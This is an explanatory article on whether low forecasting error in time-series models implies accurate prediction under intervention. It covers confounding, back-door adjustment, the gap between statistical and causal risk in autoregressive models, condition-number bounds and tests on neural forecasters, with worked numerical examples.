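# Statistical and causal risk in time-series forecasters: does good forecasting mean good prediction under intervention?

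## What is the difference between forecasting a series and forecasting the effect of changing it?

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a shop's weekly sales or the hourly load on a power grid. Forecasting means predicting later entries from earlier ones, and a forecaster is any procedure that does this, from a one-line formula to a large neural network.

To compare forecasters, analysts use a loss function, which turns each miss into a number. The usual choice is squared error, the square of the difference between forecast and outcome, so a miss of ten units counts a hundred times as much as a miss of one. A forecaster's expected loss, or risk, is the average loss it would have over an unlimited supply of new data. Analysts cannot observe the risk, but they can estimate it by averaging the loss on data held back from the fitting. When people call a forecaster good,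 they nearly always mean that this estimate is low.

A forecast describes a process that keeps running as it always has. People who pay for forecasts often want to know what would happen if they intervened, which is a separate question. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026) warn in *From Forecasting to World Modeling* that a retailer can have accurate sales forecasts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them about a price change.

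### Seeing a high price and setting one

Suppose a shop raises its prices before holidays. Its records, with made-up numbers, cover 100 weeks:

| | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 75 weeks, 100 sales each | 5 weeks, 80 sales each |
| Holiday weeks | 5 weeks, 200 sales each | 15 weeks, 180 sales each |

The high price reduces weekly sales by 20 in both holiday and ordinary weeks, but someone who has only the prices and sales figures would see the opposite pattern. The 20 high-price weeks average 155 sales and the 80 low-price weeks about 106, so a forecaster that predicts sales from price alone should predict more sales when the price is high. For a passer-by who sees the high price and wants to predict that week's sales, 155 is the right number, but it would mislead an owner who is deciding what to charge. Charging the high price all year would bring 180 sales a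 week in the holidays and 80 otherwise, an average of 100, while charging the low price all year would average 120.

If X is the price and Y is the sales, P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of sales among the weeks in which the price happened to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of sales when somebody sets the price to x, whatever the shop would otherwise have charged. The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) that ordinary probability cannot express the second distribution, because a joint distribution describes how variables occur together under fixed conditions and does not determine how that would change if the conditions changed. For instance, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not show whether curing a symptom would cure the disease.

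Real businesses produce records like the shop's. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2017) uses hotels to illustrate the basic contrast between prediction and causal inference. Hotels raise their rates as they fill up, so high rates go with high occupancy. A chain can therefore estimate how full its competitors are from their posted prices. But the correlation is useless for predicting what a 5% rise in all the chain's own rates would do, and nobody would conclude from it that raising rates fills rooms. The error can also go the other way. Hong and colleagues consider a retailer that discounts more deeply when it expects strong demand. Low prices then coincide with high sales both because discounts increase sales and because demand was already strong, so a forecaster fitted to the records overstates how much a price increase would reduce sales.

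### What a causal forecast has to assume

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable arises from its direct causes and some noise. With H for the calendar (holiday or not), the shop's model is:

H = f_H(noise)
X = f_X(H, noise)
Y = f_Y(H, X, noise)

To represent do(X = x), one replaces the middle equation with X = x and leaves the other two unchanged. The price no longer depends on the calendar, while sales still depend on both the price and the calendar. Leaving the other equations unchanged assumes that each equation describes a mechanism that keeps working when someone changes a different one, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call autonomy. This assumption can fail if, for example, a patient changes other habits because of a treatment, or a shop's regular customers stop coming once they notice that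 prices no longer follow the season.

The construction is the same for time series, except that a variable's causes may lie in the past. *DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) generates test models in which each variable depends on others at the same moment and a few steps back. An intervention in these models overrides one variable's equation for a chosen stretch of time.

The calendar is a confounder, a common cause of the variable that the owner wants to change and of the outcome. Its part in the trouble is easy to isolate, because the passer-by's number and the owner's number are averages of the same two figures with different weights. At the high price the shop sells 180 in a holiday week and 80 in an ordinary one. Observation weights these by how common holidays are *among high-price weeks*, which is 75%, and gets 155. Intervention weights them by how common holidays are in general,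 20%, and gets 100. In symbols:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ_h P(H = h | X = x) · P(Y | X = x, H = h)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_h P(H = h) · P(Y | X = x, H = h)

Statisticians call the second formula back-door adjustment. It estimates the outcome within each level of the confounder, then averages those estimates, weighting each level by how often it normally occurs. It works only if every price has occurred in every kind of week. If the shop had never charged the high price outside the holidays, the figure of 80 could not have been calculated from the data.

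It also needs the right confounders. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no common cause of the measured variables is missing from the data. Price and sales alone do not satisfy it, since the calendar affects both. Including the calendar satisfies it, provided that nothing else affected both, such as a street festival that the owner knew about but did not record. In the simplest case, where X is not an effect of Y and the two have no common cause, the whole association between them comes from X acting on Y, so P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)).

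We can answer a causal question from a set of records only if the quantity we want is identifiable. In Pearl's definition, a quantity such as the effect of price on sales is identifiable under a list of causal assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data also give the same value for the quantity. The effect is not identifiable from the shop's price and sales columns alone, because two models with different effects fit them equally well. In the true model, holidays drive both price and sales, and the high price reduces sales by 20. In the other, the calendar has no influence and shoppers take a high price as a sign of quality, so setting the high price would raise average sales from 106 to 155. More years of the same two columns would not help distinguish the models. If we add the calendar to the data and assume that it is the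 only common cause, the effect is identifiable and equals minus 20.

Pearl concludes, despite resistance from many researchers, that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding. Some causal assumption has to come from outside the data, and only an experiment can check it. The owner could run one by tossing a coin each week to set the price.

### Two risks for one forecaster

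Vankadara, Faller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Forecasting*, turned the contrast into a pair of risks that one can compare. They worked with the vector autoregressive model, a standard tool in economics, finance and neuroscience:

x_t = A_1 x_(t-1) + A_2 x_(t-2) + ... + A_p x_(t-p) + ε_t

Here x_t is the list of all measured variables at time t. Each A is a table of fixed coefficients for a particular number of steps back, giving the weight of each variable's value at that step in the present value of each variable. The model's order, p, is the number of steps back that the dependence reaches, and ε_t is noise with mean zero that is uncorrelated across time steps. With a single variable, the model is just called autoregressive.

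The equation alone only describes how the series behaves. Vankadara and colleagues interpret it as a structural causal model, in which a coefficient represents how changing one variable would affect another. For this, they assume causal sufficiency and that no variable affects another within the same time step. Weekly shop data would violate the second assumption, since this week's price affects this week's sales.

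The statistical risk S is the expected squared error of a forecaster f that predicts x_t from a window of past values ending ω steps earlier, when the process runs undisturbed:

S = E[(x_t − f(past window))²]

For the causal risk G, an intervention sets one variable at the last time step of that window to a value x\*. The forecaster receives the altered window, the process continues from there, and the risk is again the expected squared error. This error depends on x\*, and an extreme value, such as a price of a million, would ruin almost any forecast for reasons that have little to do with cause and effect. Vankadara and colleagues therefore average over x\*, drawing it from the variable's marginal distribution, which is the spread of values it takes when nobody intervenes. The altered value is then ordinary by itself, but the intervention removes the variable's usual link to everything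 that tends to move with it. This puts the two risks on a common scale.

The shop example illustrates the definitions, although its forecasters predict sales from the same week's price. For S, the weeks are those in the records. For G, the price is still high in one week out of five, but those weeks are chosen without regard to the calendar.

| Forecaster | S | G |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the price, guesses the recorded averages (155 or 106) | 844 | 2,356 |
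| Sees the price, guesses the averages under intervention (100 or 120) | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Sees the price and the calendar | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who has only price and sales data, and who picks the forecaster with the lowest error on held-out records, will choose the one in the top row over the one below it, even though the lower one is right about the effect of price. Athey makes the same point about econometric models in general. When prices and quantities rise together in the data, a model with the true causal effect must fit an ordinary test set worse, and it predicts better only when the firm actually changes its prices.

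The zeros in the bottom row arise partly because the toy example has no noise and nothing to estimate. With coefficients fitted to a limited sample, G can far exceed S even when no common cause is missing. G is also hard to measure. We can estimate S by averaging errors on past data, but those data seldom contain interventions, so the practical question is how much a low S can guarantee about G.

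### When a forecast is enough

Many decisions need no causal model. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrast someone in a drought deciding whether to pay for a rain dance with someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the second person needs only the chance of rain, estimated from whatever correlations predict it best.

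Their formula separates the two. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the value of the decision with the weather held fixed. It depends on Y, since an umbrella is more useful when it rains, so computing it requires a prediction. The product after the plus sign is the value the decision has through its effect on the weather, and computing it requires a causal estimate. For the umbrella, ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero, so the product is zero too. The rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so only the product remains.

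Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the US public insurance for the elderly. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who will soon die of something else. They used 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. They excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself may cause them, in which case ∂Y/∂X₀ would not be zero. In their simulation, replacing the riskiest tenth of patients with eligible people at middling risk averted 10,512 futile operations. Prediction alone produced this large gain by identifying whom not to operate on, but identifying who would benefit most from surgery is a causal question, as Athey points out about such cases generally.

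A forecaster in use can differ from the umbrella case in two ways. First, people may use it to predict what an action would do. Some recent forecasting models accept a planned future path for a price, a drug dose or a machine setting. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, describes how planners enter two different plans into these models and read the difference between the forecasts as the effect of switching plans. That effect depends on P(Y | do(X = x)), but the model was trained to estimate P(Y | X = x). Second, even if nobody uses the model to evaluate an action, the forecast itself can affect events once people hear it. The course notes *Predictions Affecting Outcomes* give the example of a forecast that a bank will become insolvent, which can make depositors rush to withdraw their money.

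## How far can the two errors part when nothing is hidden?

If the data include every common cause and no variable affects another within the same time step, the true coefficients of a vector autoregressive model give both the lowest statistical risk and the lowest causal risk. But forecasters have to estimate those coefficients from limited data, and Vankadara and colleagues showed that estimation errors can barely affect ordinary forecasts yet cause large errors in predictions under intervention.

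The intuition comes from a slowly changing series, in which x_t is close to both x_(t-1) and x_(t-2). A model that puts all its weight on x_(t-1) and one that puts all its weight on x_(t-2) would forecast about equally well, because the two past values are almost the same. But if somebody sets those values independently, one high and one low, the models give very different forecasts, and at most one can be right.

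### A worked example

Take a single series, scaled to have mean zero and variance one, in which each value is 0.95 times the previous value plus noise:

x_t = 0.95 x_(t-1) + 0 · x_(t-2) + ε_t

Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, and the noise has variance 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. An analyst fits a model with two lags and gets coefficients of 0.45 and 0.50 instead of 0.95 and 0. The ideal forecast minus the fitted one is

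0.95 x_(t-1) − (0.45 x_(t-1) + 0.50 x_(t-2)) = 0.5 (x_(t-1) − x_(t-2))

so the analyst's forecast is off by half of the latest change in the series. In undisturbed data that change is small. Now let an intervention replace x_(t-1) with a fresh draw from the series' usual range of values, regardless of x_(t-2). The difference between the two is then a difference between unrelated numbers, and its variance rises from 0.1 to 2.

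| | Undisturbed | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of x_(t-1) − x_(t-2) | 0.1 | 2 |
| Error from the wrong coefficients (a quarter of that) | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Error from the noise | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Total | S = 0.1225 | G = 0.5975 |

The causal risk is almost five times the statistical risk. The part of the error that comes from the wrong coefficients has grown twentyfold.

Vankadara and colleagues derive the difference in general. For a single series and a forecast one step ahead, with true coefficients a_k and estimates â_k, it is

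|G − S| = 2 · |(a_1 − â_1) · Σ_(k≥2) (a_k − â_k) γ_(k−1)|

where γ_j is the covariance between values j steps apart. In the example this gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, which matches 0.5975 − 0.1225.

Because the formula is a product, the gap is zero if the coefficient on the altered value is right, however wrong the others are, or if the altered value is uncorrelated with the rest of the window. A one-lag model of a one-lag process has no gap, since the intervention breaks no link that affects the forecast. With several series, correlations between them affect the gap in the same way as correlations over time, so two prices that always move together can produce a gap just as two neighbouring values of one price can.

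G can also be smaller than S. If the analyst's estimates had been 0.45 and −0.50, both too low, the two mistakes would have reinforced each other in undisturbed data, giving S = 1.07 and the same G as before. But fitting selects models with a low S, so it removes mistakes that reinforce each other in the observed data and leaves those that cancel out there but show up under intervention.

### The condition number

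For a series with unit variance, Vankadara and colleagues write the ratio of the risks as

G / S = [(â − a)ᵀ(â − a) + σ²] / [(â − a)ᵀ Σ (â − a) + σ²]

Here a and â are the lists of true and estimated coefficients, σ² is the noise variance, and Σ is the autocovariance matrix, which contains the covariances between all the values in the forecaster's window. The ratio is exact if there are two lags, or if the intervention sets every past value independently. If the intervention sets only one of three or more past values, the others remain correlated with each other.

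The numerator weights mistakes in every lag equally, while the denominator weights them by how much the observed data vary in the corresponding direction. In the example, the sum of the two values in the window varies a lot and their difference varies little. Scaled to unit length, these two combinations have variances of 1.95 and 0.05, which are the eigenvalues of Σ. The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, here 39. A high κ means that the data vary very little in some direction, so we can learn little from them about the coefficients in that direction. In the limit where x_t always equals x_(t-1), the smallest eigenvalue is zero, and an analyst could move any amount of weight from one lag to the other without changing S.

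Proposition 1 in the paper uses κ to limit the gap for any number of series and lags:

|G − S| ≤ (2κ − 1)(S − σ²)

For the example, the bound is 77 × 0.025 = 1.925, about four times the true gap. No general bound based on κ could be much tighter. Vankadara and colleagues show that when a two-lag model's mistake lies in the least-varying direction, the gap is exactly (κ − 1)/2 times S − σ². The example is such a case, and its gap is 19 × 0.025 = 0.475. But κ describes only the worst case. If the analyst had correctly estimated the second coefficient as zero, there would have been no gap, even with κ still at 39.

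Theorem 1 links the causal risk to an error that can be measured. With high probability, and for every model in the class at once, G is at most 2κ times the sum of three terms. The first is the average squared error on the training data, with very large errors capped. The second is the Rademacher complexity, which penalizes flexibility by measuring how well models in the class can fit pure noise. The third is a penalty for limited data, which is larger when the series changes slowly, because consecutive values then carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

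Vankadara and colleagues take this to suggest that, with enough data and a simple enough class of models, the causal error will be close to the measured one, but the theorem supports a much weaker conclusion. Even with unlimited data and the true coefficients, the first term would be the noise variance, so the theorem would guarantee only that G is below 78 × 0.0975, or about 7.6. A forecaster that always predicted the mean would have a causal risk of only 1. Proposition 1 avoids this problem by subtracting σ² from S, but an analyst seldom knows σ².

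### What more data can and cannot fix

A model is well-specified if it can represent the true process. As more data arrive, the estimates of a well-specified model approach the true coefficients. Every term in the gap contains a difference between a true and an estimated coefficient, so the gap shrinks to zero and both risks approach σ².

In the worked example, the usual large-sample formula for least squares gives each of the two coefficients a standard error of about 1/√n after n time steps. A mistake of 0.5 in a coefficient would be five standard errors with 100 steps, which is very unlikely, but it would be unremarkable with ten. Averaged over possible samples, the mistakes add about 0.2/n to S and 2/n to G. With 100 steps, S is about 0.099 and G about 0.118, a modest gap. The mistakes add ten times as much to the error under intervention as to the ordinary forecasting error at every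 sample size, but both amounts become small as n grows.

A cleverer way of fitting would not help much. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models fitted on one distribution of inputs and used on another. They assumed independent observations, so their theorems do not strictly cover time series. For a well-specified model, they proved that the added error of a standard maximum-likelihood fit is at most of the order of

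Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation reveals about the coefficients, under the old and new distributions. They also proved that no method using the same data can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a linear model with the example's correlations, the trace is about 20.5, compared with 2 if the distribution does not change, which is the same factor of ten.

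More data may not close the gap if the model leaves out a lag that matters. Let the true process be

x_t = 0.475 x_(t-1) + 0.5 x_(t-2) + ε_t

again scaled to variance one, so that the noise variance is 0.073. Neighbouring values again have a correlation of 0.95, and an analyst who fits a single lag to unlimited data will arrive at a coefficient of 0.95.

| Forecaster | S | G |
|---|---|---|
| One lag, coefficient 0.95 (best for S) | 0.098 | 0.549 |
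| One lag, coefficient 0.475 (the true effect of the last value) | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Both lags, true coefficients | 0.073 | 0.073 |

In ordinary forecasting, the model in the top row has an error only slightly above the best possible, but under intervention it does no better than always predicting the mean. The value two steps back affects both the last value and the next one, so it confounds them, as the calendar did in the shop example. It is in the data, but the one-lag model leaves it out. The best coefficient for forecasting therefore differs from the best one for predicting under intervention. The same is true under hidden confounding, for which *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) derives the two coefficients separately.

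An analyst can guard against this by including more lags than seem necessary. But the worked example began with an unnecessary second lag, and limited data may barely determine the coefficient that each extra lag adds.

### The size and kind of intervention

G averages over interventions of ordinary size, and larger ones cost more. Vankadara and colleagues also analyse interventions that add an amount α to the current value instead of replacing it. In that case

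G − S = (a_1 − â_1)² α²

The analyst in the first example expects each added unit to raise the next value by 0.45, but it will raise it by 0.95. The forecast therefore misses half of any added amount α, which adds 0.25α² to the squared error. An intervention of one standard deviation adds 0.25 to the error, and one of three standard deviations adds 2.25. The correlations do not appear in this formula, because the intervention leaves them intact, but they are why the coefficient could be so wrong without an obvious loss of accuracy.

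A forecaster can be wrong about the early effects of a push and still be right about the eventual effect of a sustained one. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (2024) gives a formula for the effect of adding a constant F to the series at every step from some time on. The effect h steps later is the sum of Φ_l F for l from 0 to h, where Φ_l is the effect that a one-off push of one unit still has after l steps. In the example, the true effect after one step is 1.95F and the fitted model implies 1.45F, but in the long run both models imply 20F. This is because the long-run effect depends only on the sum of the coefficients, which is 0.95 in both models and which the data determine well.

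The gap also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For the original intervention in the example, it is 0.475, 0.086, 0.211 and 0.113 at one, two, three and four steps ahead. Vankadara and colleagues show that the gap eventually decays exponentially if both the true process and the fitted model are stable, meaning that disturbances fade over time. If either is unstable, the gap can grow without limit.

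### Ten thousand random processes

To see how often large gaps occur, Vankadara and colleagues simulated 10,000 random autoregressive processes for each of their main plots. They drew every coefficient uniformly between −2 and 2, discarded non-stationary processes, and set the noise variance to one. They fitted each model by least squares to 100 time steps and tested it on 1,000 more. For processes with three, five and seven lags, the causal error was often several times the statistical error. Ridge, lasso and elastic-net regression, which pull the estimates toward zero to avoid overfitting, did not remove the pattern.

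They then sorted the processes by κ into groups of 500. The largest gap in each group rose with κ roughly as the theory predicts, up to a constant factor. Gaps were much smaller with more data. For processes with five lags and ridge regression, the average gap fell from 13.28 with 10 training steps to 0.48 with 100 and 0.18 with 1,000. Outliers inflate the first two averages (the standard deviations were 264.54 and 4.35), so most processes had gaps far below those averages.

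These simulations confirm the effect of κ derived in the theorems. They are poor evidence of how large the gap is in practice, because there is no reason to think that sales or electricity loads have coefficients drawn uniformly between −2 and 2.

### Neural networks and the disagreement test

In the last part of their 2022 conference paper, Vankadara and colleagues trained three neural forecasters that were popular at the time. DeepAR is a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step. WaveNet is a convolutional network that its developers built for speech. The third was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Each was trained with default settings on three sets of hourly data: series from many sources in the M4 forecasting competition, the electricity use of 370 customers, and the occupancy of freeway lanes around San Francisco.

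To imitate an intervention, they replaced the last value before the forecast with one drawn at random, either from the other series at the same moment or from the same series' past. Because the intervention was only simulated, there was no true outcome to compare the forecasts with, so they trained two copies of each network and measured how much the copies' forecasts differed. If two forecasts of the same number differ by ten, at least one is off by five or more, so half the disagreement is a lower bound on the worse copy's error. In the first worked example, a copy with the true coefficients and a copy with the analyst's would differ by about 0.16 in undisturbed data and 0.71 after the intervention.

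The copies often disagreed more after the replacement than before it. WaveNet's disagreement rose about tenfold when the value came from another series, while the transformer's hardly changed. Vankadara and colleagues also recorded the average width of each network's 80% prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome four times in five:

| Data and network | Undisturbed | Value from another series | Value from the same series |
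|---|---|---|---|
| M4, DeepAR | 940 | 1,329 | 953 |
| M4, WaveNet | 1,254 | 3,445 | 1,613 |
| M4, transformer | 1,259 | 1,355 | 1,256 |
| Electricity, DeepAR | 382 | 450 | 376 |
| Electricity, WaveNet | 471 | 799 | 588 |
| Electricity, transformer | 413 | 576 | 407 |

The large increases in the middle column may have little to do with cause and effect. M4 series come from different sources and electricity customers differ in size, so a value from another series can be far outside a series' normal range. The traffic data are consistent with this explanation. Every traffic series is an occupancy rate on the same scale, and a value from another lane widened the intervals slightly less than a value from the same lane's past. The right-hand column is closer to the intervention in the theory. In that column, only WaveNet's intervals widened noticeably on the M4 and electricity data, by 25 to 30%.

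Vankadara and colleagues suggest interval width as a warning sign of causal risk because it requires no second model, but it can easily fail. A linear autoregressive model with constant noise gives one-step intervals of the same width whatever its inputs are, so in the worked example the width would stay the same while the squared error grew fivefold. We therefore cannot tell from the M4 experiment whether the transformer's intervals stayed steady because it handled the intervention well or because it was overconfident. Vankadara and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not tune the networks and that the data probably lack some common causes. Practitioners have since adopted large pretrained forecasters, which Bai audited in 2026.

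Disagreement has a similar weakness to interval width. Two copies of one network can share a mistake, so low disagreement doesn't prove that they are accurate, although high disagreement does prove that at least one has a high error. Disagreement also has to be compared with a baseline, because accurate forecasters disagree even when nobody intervenes. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 neural architectures on 11 datasets and found that models with nearly equal accuracy often forecast quite different paths, sometimes predicting changes in opposite directions. It also proved that equal accuracy constrains individual forecasts less as the forecast period gets longer.

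Later researchers have tried to make the test more demanding, for example by training the second model as a critic that agrees with the first on the original data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. If even this critic disagrees little on the new data, agreement becomes more reassuring. *ODD* (2025) refines this approach for classifiers. In *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, Crasson and Nabet (2024) instead replaced the missing outcomes with effects estimated from regression discontinuities, where a treatment such as a price jumps at a known threshold, so that cases just on either side are otherwise alike. Their causally trained models came 36% closer to those estimates than ordinary forecasting models did, but only 1% closer than an existing causal model.

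In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turned the argument from disagreement into a theorem for systems of yes-or-no variables. They defined a model's interventional risk as the share of permitted interventions for which it gives the wrong answer. Any method that learns from observations alone has a worst-case risk of at least half the largest share of permitted interventions on which two models that fit the observations perfectly disagree. If some combinations of values never occur without intervention, more observations cannot lower this bound. This case corresponds to an infinite κ in the linear theory, where the two past values are always identical.

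The proposed remedy is to repeatedly pick an intervention on which the remaining models disagree, carry it out, and discard the models that predicted its result incorrectly. The procedure stops when no permitted intervention within a cost limit separates the remaining models. If the original candidates included the true model, all the remaining models then correctly predict every such intervention. An analyst usually cannot verify from observations that the true model was included.

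### Later theory

Later work has mostly extended one part of the theory at a time. The proof of Theorem 1 cuts the series into blocks long enough to be nearly independent, so its penalty for limited data shrinks with the number of blocks rather than the number of time steps. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) proved that, with squared error and many common classes of models, this reduction in effective sample size largely disappears once the series is long enough. The result improves the bound on S but does not change the factor of κ.

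Slow series are also close to instability, where κ grows without limit. *Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studied learning from many independent series instead of a single long one. It found that once there are about as many series as input variables, the worst-case error of linear regression falls as fast as it would with the same number of independent observations, even if the process is not strictly stable. The paper also derived bounds on the error in the coefficients. These matter more for interventions because the size of the coefficient error appears in the numerator of G/S.

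For nonlinear models, κ no longer describes the problem, because a curve fitted in one region may be wrong in another. *Covariate shift in nonparametric regression with Markovian design* (Trottner, 2023) replaces it with a measure of coverage. This is the average of 1/p over the inputs the forecaster will face, where p is the share of the training distribution within a small distance of each input. It is large if the new inputs fall where training data are rare, as happens when an intervention pairs a high last value with a low one before it. Trottner's guarantee allows the inputs to depend on each other over time, but assumes that the noise averages zero given the whole sequence of inputs. That excludes forecasting a series from its own past, because today's noise becomes part of tomorrow's input. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (2026) extends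 this kind of guarantee to deep networks.

A system can have several basins, which are sets of states that each lead to different long-run behaviour, and the training data may contain no states from some of them. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) points out that states in a missing basin can follow a different dynamical law from the one the model learned. If an intervention pushes the system into such a basin, the forecaster's accuracy on past data does not indicate how well it will predict there.

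## What changes when a common cause is hidden?

If the data include every common cause and the model can represent the process, the gap between statistical and causal risk shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. If a common cause is hidden, the gap can remain even with unlimited data, and the forecaster with the lower statistical risk can have the higher causal risk.

### An example in which the ranking flips

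Suppose a firm advertises more when demand is strong, and nobody records demand. Let Z be demand, X advertising and Y sales, each measured as a deviation from its average:

X = Z + noise
Y = X + Z + noise

Z and the two noises are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. An extra unit of advertising raises sales by one unit, so the true effect is 1. But in the records, advertising also tends to be higher when demand is higher. Half of X's variance of 2 comes from Z, so when X is one unit higher, Z is half a unit higher on average. The best forecast of sales from advertising is therefore 1.5X, with 1 for the effect of advertising and 0.5 for the demand that usually accompanies it.

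On the firm's records, a forecaster that predicts 1.5X has an expected squared error of 1.5. A forecaster that uses the true effect predicts X. It misses by Z plus noise, so its expected squared error is 2.

Suppose someone now sets advertising at random, independently of demand but with the same variance of 2. The forecaster with slope 1 is still off by Z plus noise, so its error is still 2. The forecaster with slope 1.5 also adds 0.5X to account for demand, but advertising no longer tracks demand. This adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to its error, for a total of 2.5, so the forecaster with slope 1 now predicts better.

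*Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* derives both risks for linear models in general. For a forecaster with slope b, the formulas here become

S = 2(b − 1.5)² + 1.5

G = 2(b − 1)² + 2

Half of the associational forecaster's gap of 1 comes from using the wrong slope. The other half would remain even with the right slope, because advertising no longer gives any information about demand.

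More data make the estimate more precise but don't remove its bias. The estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.09 with 100 observations and about 0.009 with 10,000. As the sample grows, the estimate converges to 1.5 and its confidence interval narrows around that value, excluding the true effect more strongly.

### A second model with the same data

Perhaps demand has nothing to do with it. Let X vary by itself with variance 2, and let

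Y = 1.5X + noise of variance 1.5

This model has no confounder, and the true effect is 1.5. But X still has variance 2, Y has variance 6, and their covariance is 3. Means, variances and covariances determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models produce the same distribution of X and Y.

| Forecaster | S in either model | G with hidden demand | G with no confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
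| Slope 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two models are observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of observed data. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out that any finite sample has the same likelihood under both, so only an intervention could provide evidence against one of them. A benchmark built only from observations of X and Y cannot distinguish the two models, whatever its size or scoring rule. It will rank slope 1.5 first in both cases, although that is the wrong slope for predicting the effects of interventions if demand is hidden. Bai used pairs of models like these to test pretrained forecasters.

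The records are compatible with any effect of advertising. For example, suppose Z has variance 1.8, X is Z plus noise of variance 0.2, and Y is (5/3)Z plus noise of variance 1. Then advertising has no effect, but the data look the same as before.

The problem also arises when the variables are not normally distributed. For any joint distribution of X and Y, we can construct an unconfounded model that reproduces it by drawing X from its usual distribution and then drawing Y from P(Y | X). In that model, a forecaster that has learned P(Y | X) perfectly gives correct causal answers, but observations of X and Y cannot show whether the model is true. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves more generally that, without further assumptions, the observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that the missing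 information can be large. It constructs systems of n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer the observational questions, but answering the interventional ones takes on the order of n² bits.

Regularization shrinks estimates toward zero, which can bring the estimate closer to the true effect in the advertising example, where the observed slope is too large. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, found that strong regularization can make a regression more likely to contain some causal truth, but warned against using this as a reason to ignore confounding. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much of the observed slope comes from confounding, which is a third in the advertising example and all of it in the model where advertising does nothing. The data are also compatible with a true effect of 3 that hidden demand partly masks, in which case shrinking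 the slope would make the estimate worse. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* shows that causal learning needs more shrinkage than forecasting if the effect and the confounding are unrelated, but that assumption also has to come from outside the data.

### Measuring the confounder

Suppose the firm had recorded demand. Among months with the same demand, sales rise by one unit for each extra unit of advertising, so the true effect is visible. Back-door adjustment then works as it did for the shop, with demand in place of the calendar. In months when the firm happened to spend X = 2, demand averaged 1 and sales averaged 3. If the firm sets X = 2 regardless of demand, demand averages 0 and sales average 2. In general,

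E[Y | X = x] = x + E[Z | X = x] = 1.5x

E[Y | do(X = x)] = x + E[Z] = x

A forecaster that uses both advertising and demand predicts X + Z, and its statistical and causal risks are both 1. It beats the other two forecasters on the records and under intervention, so using it removes the trade-off between accuracy and causal correctness.

The extra column makes the effect identifiable because the rival models imply different average sales for months with X = 0 and Z = 1. The average is 1 if demand affects sales directly, and 0 if demand affects only advertising and each unit of advertising raises sales by 1.5. More data now help to tell these models apart, provided that no second common cause is hidden.

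Like the shop's prices, advertising must vary among months with equal demand. Here the noise in X provides this variation, and the estimated effect has a standard error of about 1/√n. If the noise had a variance of only 0.01, the standard error would be ten times larger. With no noise, advertising would equal demand, and recording demand would not help. Data recorded under an automatic controller can come close to this case, because the controller sets X by a fixed rule.

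Adding every available column is not safe either. Pearl's back-door criterion, which Bai uses to prove when an ideal forecaster gives causal answers, requires the adjustment variables to block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. It also requires that none of the adjustment variables be an effect of X. For example, if advertising worked only by bringing people into the shop, it would appear to do nothing among weeks with the same number of visitors.

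Thumm and colleagues built both situations into their DoTime benchmark. In one structure, a recorded common cause links two variables that have no effect on each other, so adjusting for it correctly gives an effect of zero. In another, the common cause is hidden and the effect is not identifiable. They included this second structure to test how gracefully methods fail.

### What time order adds

Causes come before their effects, so time order rules out some explanations. Without dates, the advertising records would also fit a model in which sales drive advertising (X = 0.5Y + noise of variance 0.5) and advertising has no effect on sales. If the advertising came first, we can discard that model. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012) proved in *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models* that time order can reveal the whole causal graph even in linear systems with normal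 noise, where undated observations generally cannot. Their result requires that nothing is hidden, every series depends on its own past, the series do not feed back on one another, and no effects cancel out exactly.

Under the back-door criterion, the variables we adjust for cannot be effects of the action. Past values always meet this condition because they come before the action, but adjusting for them may still fail to block a path through a hidden common cause.

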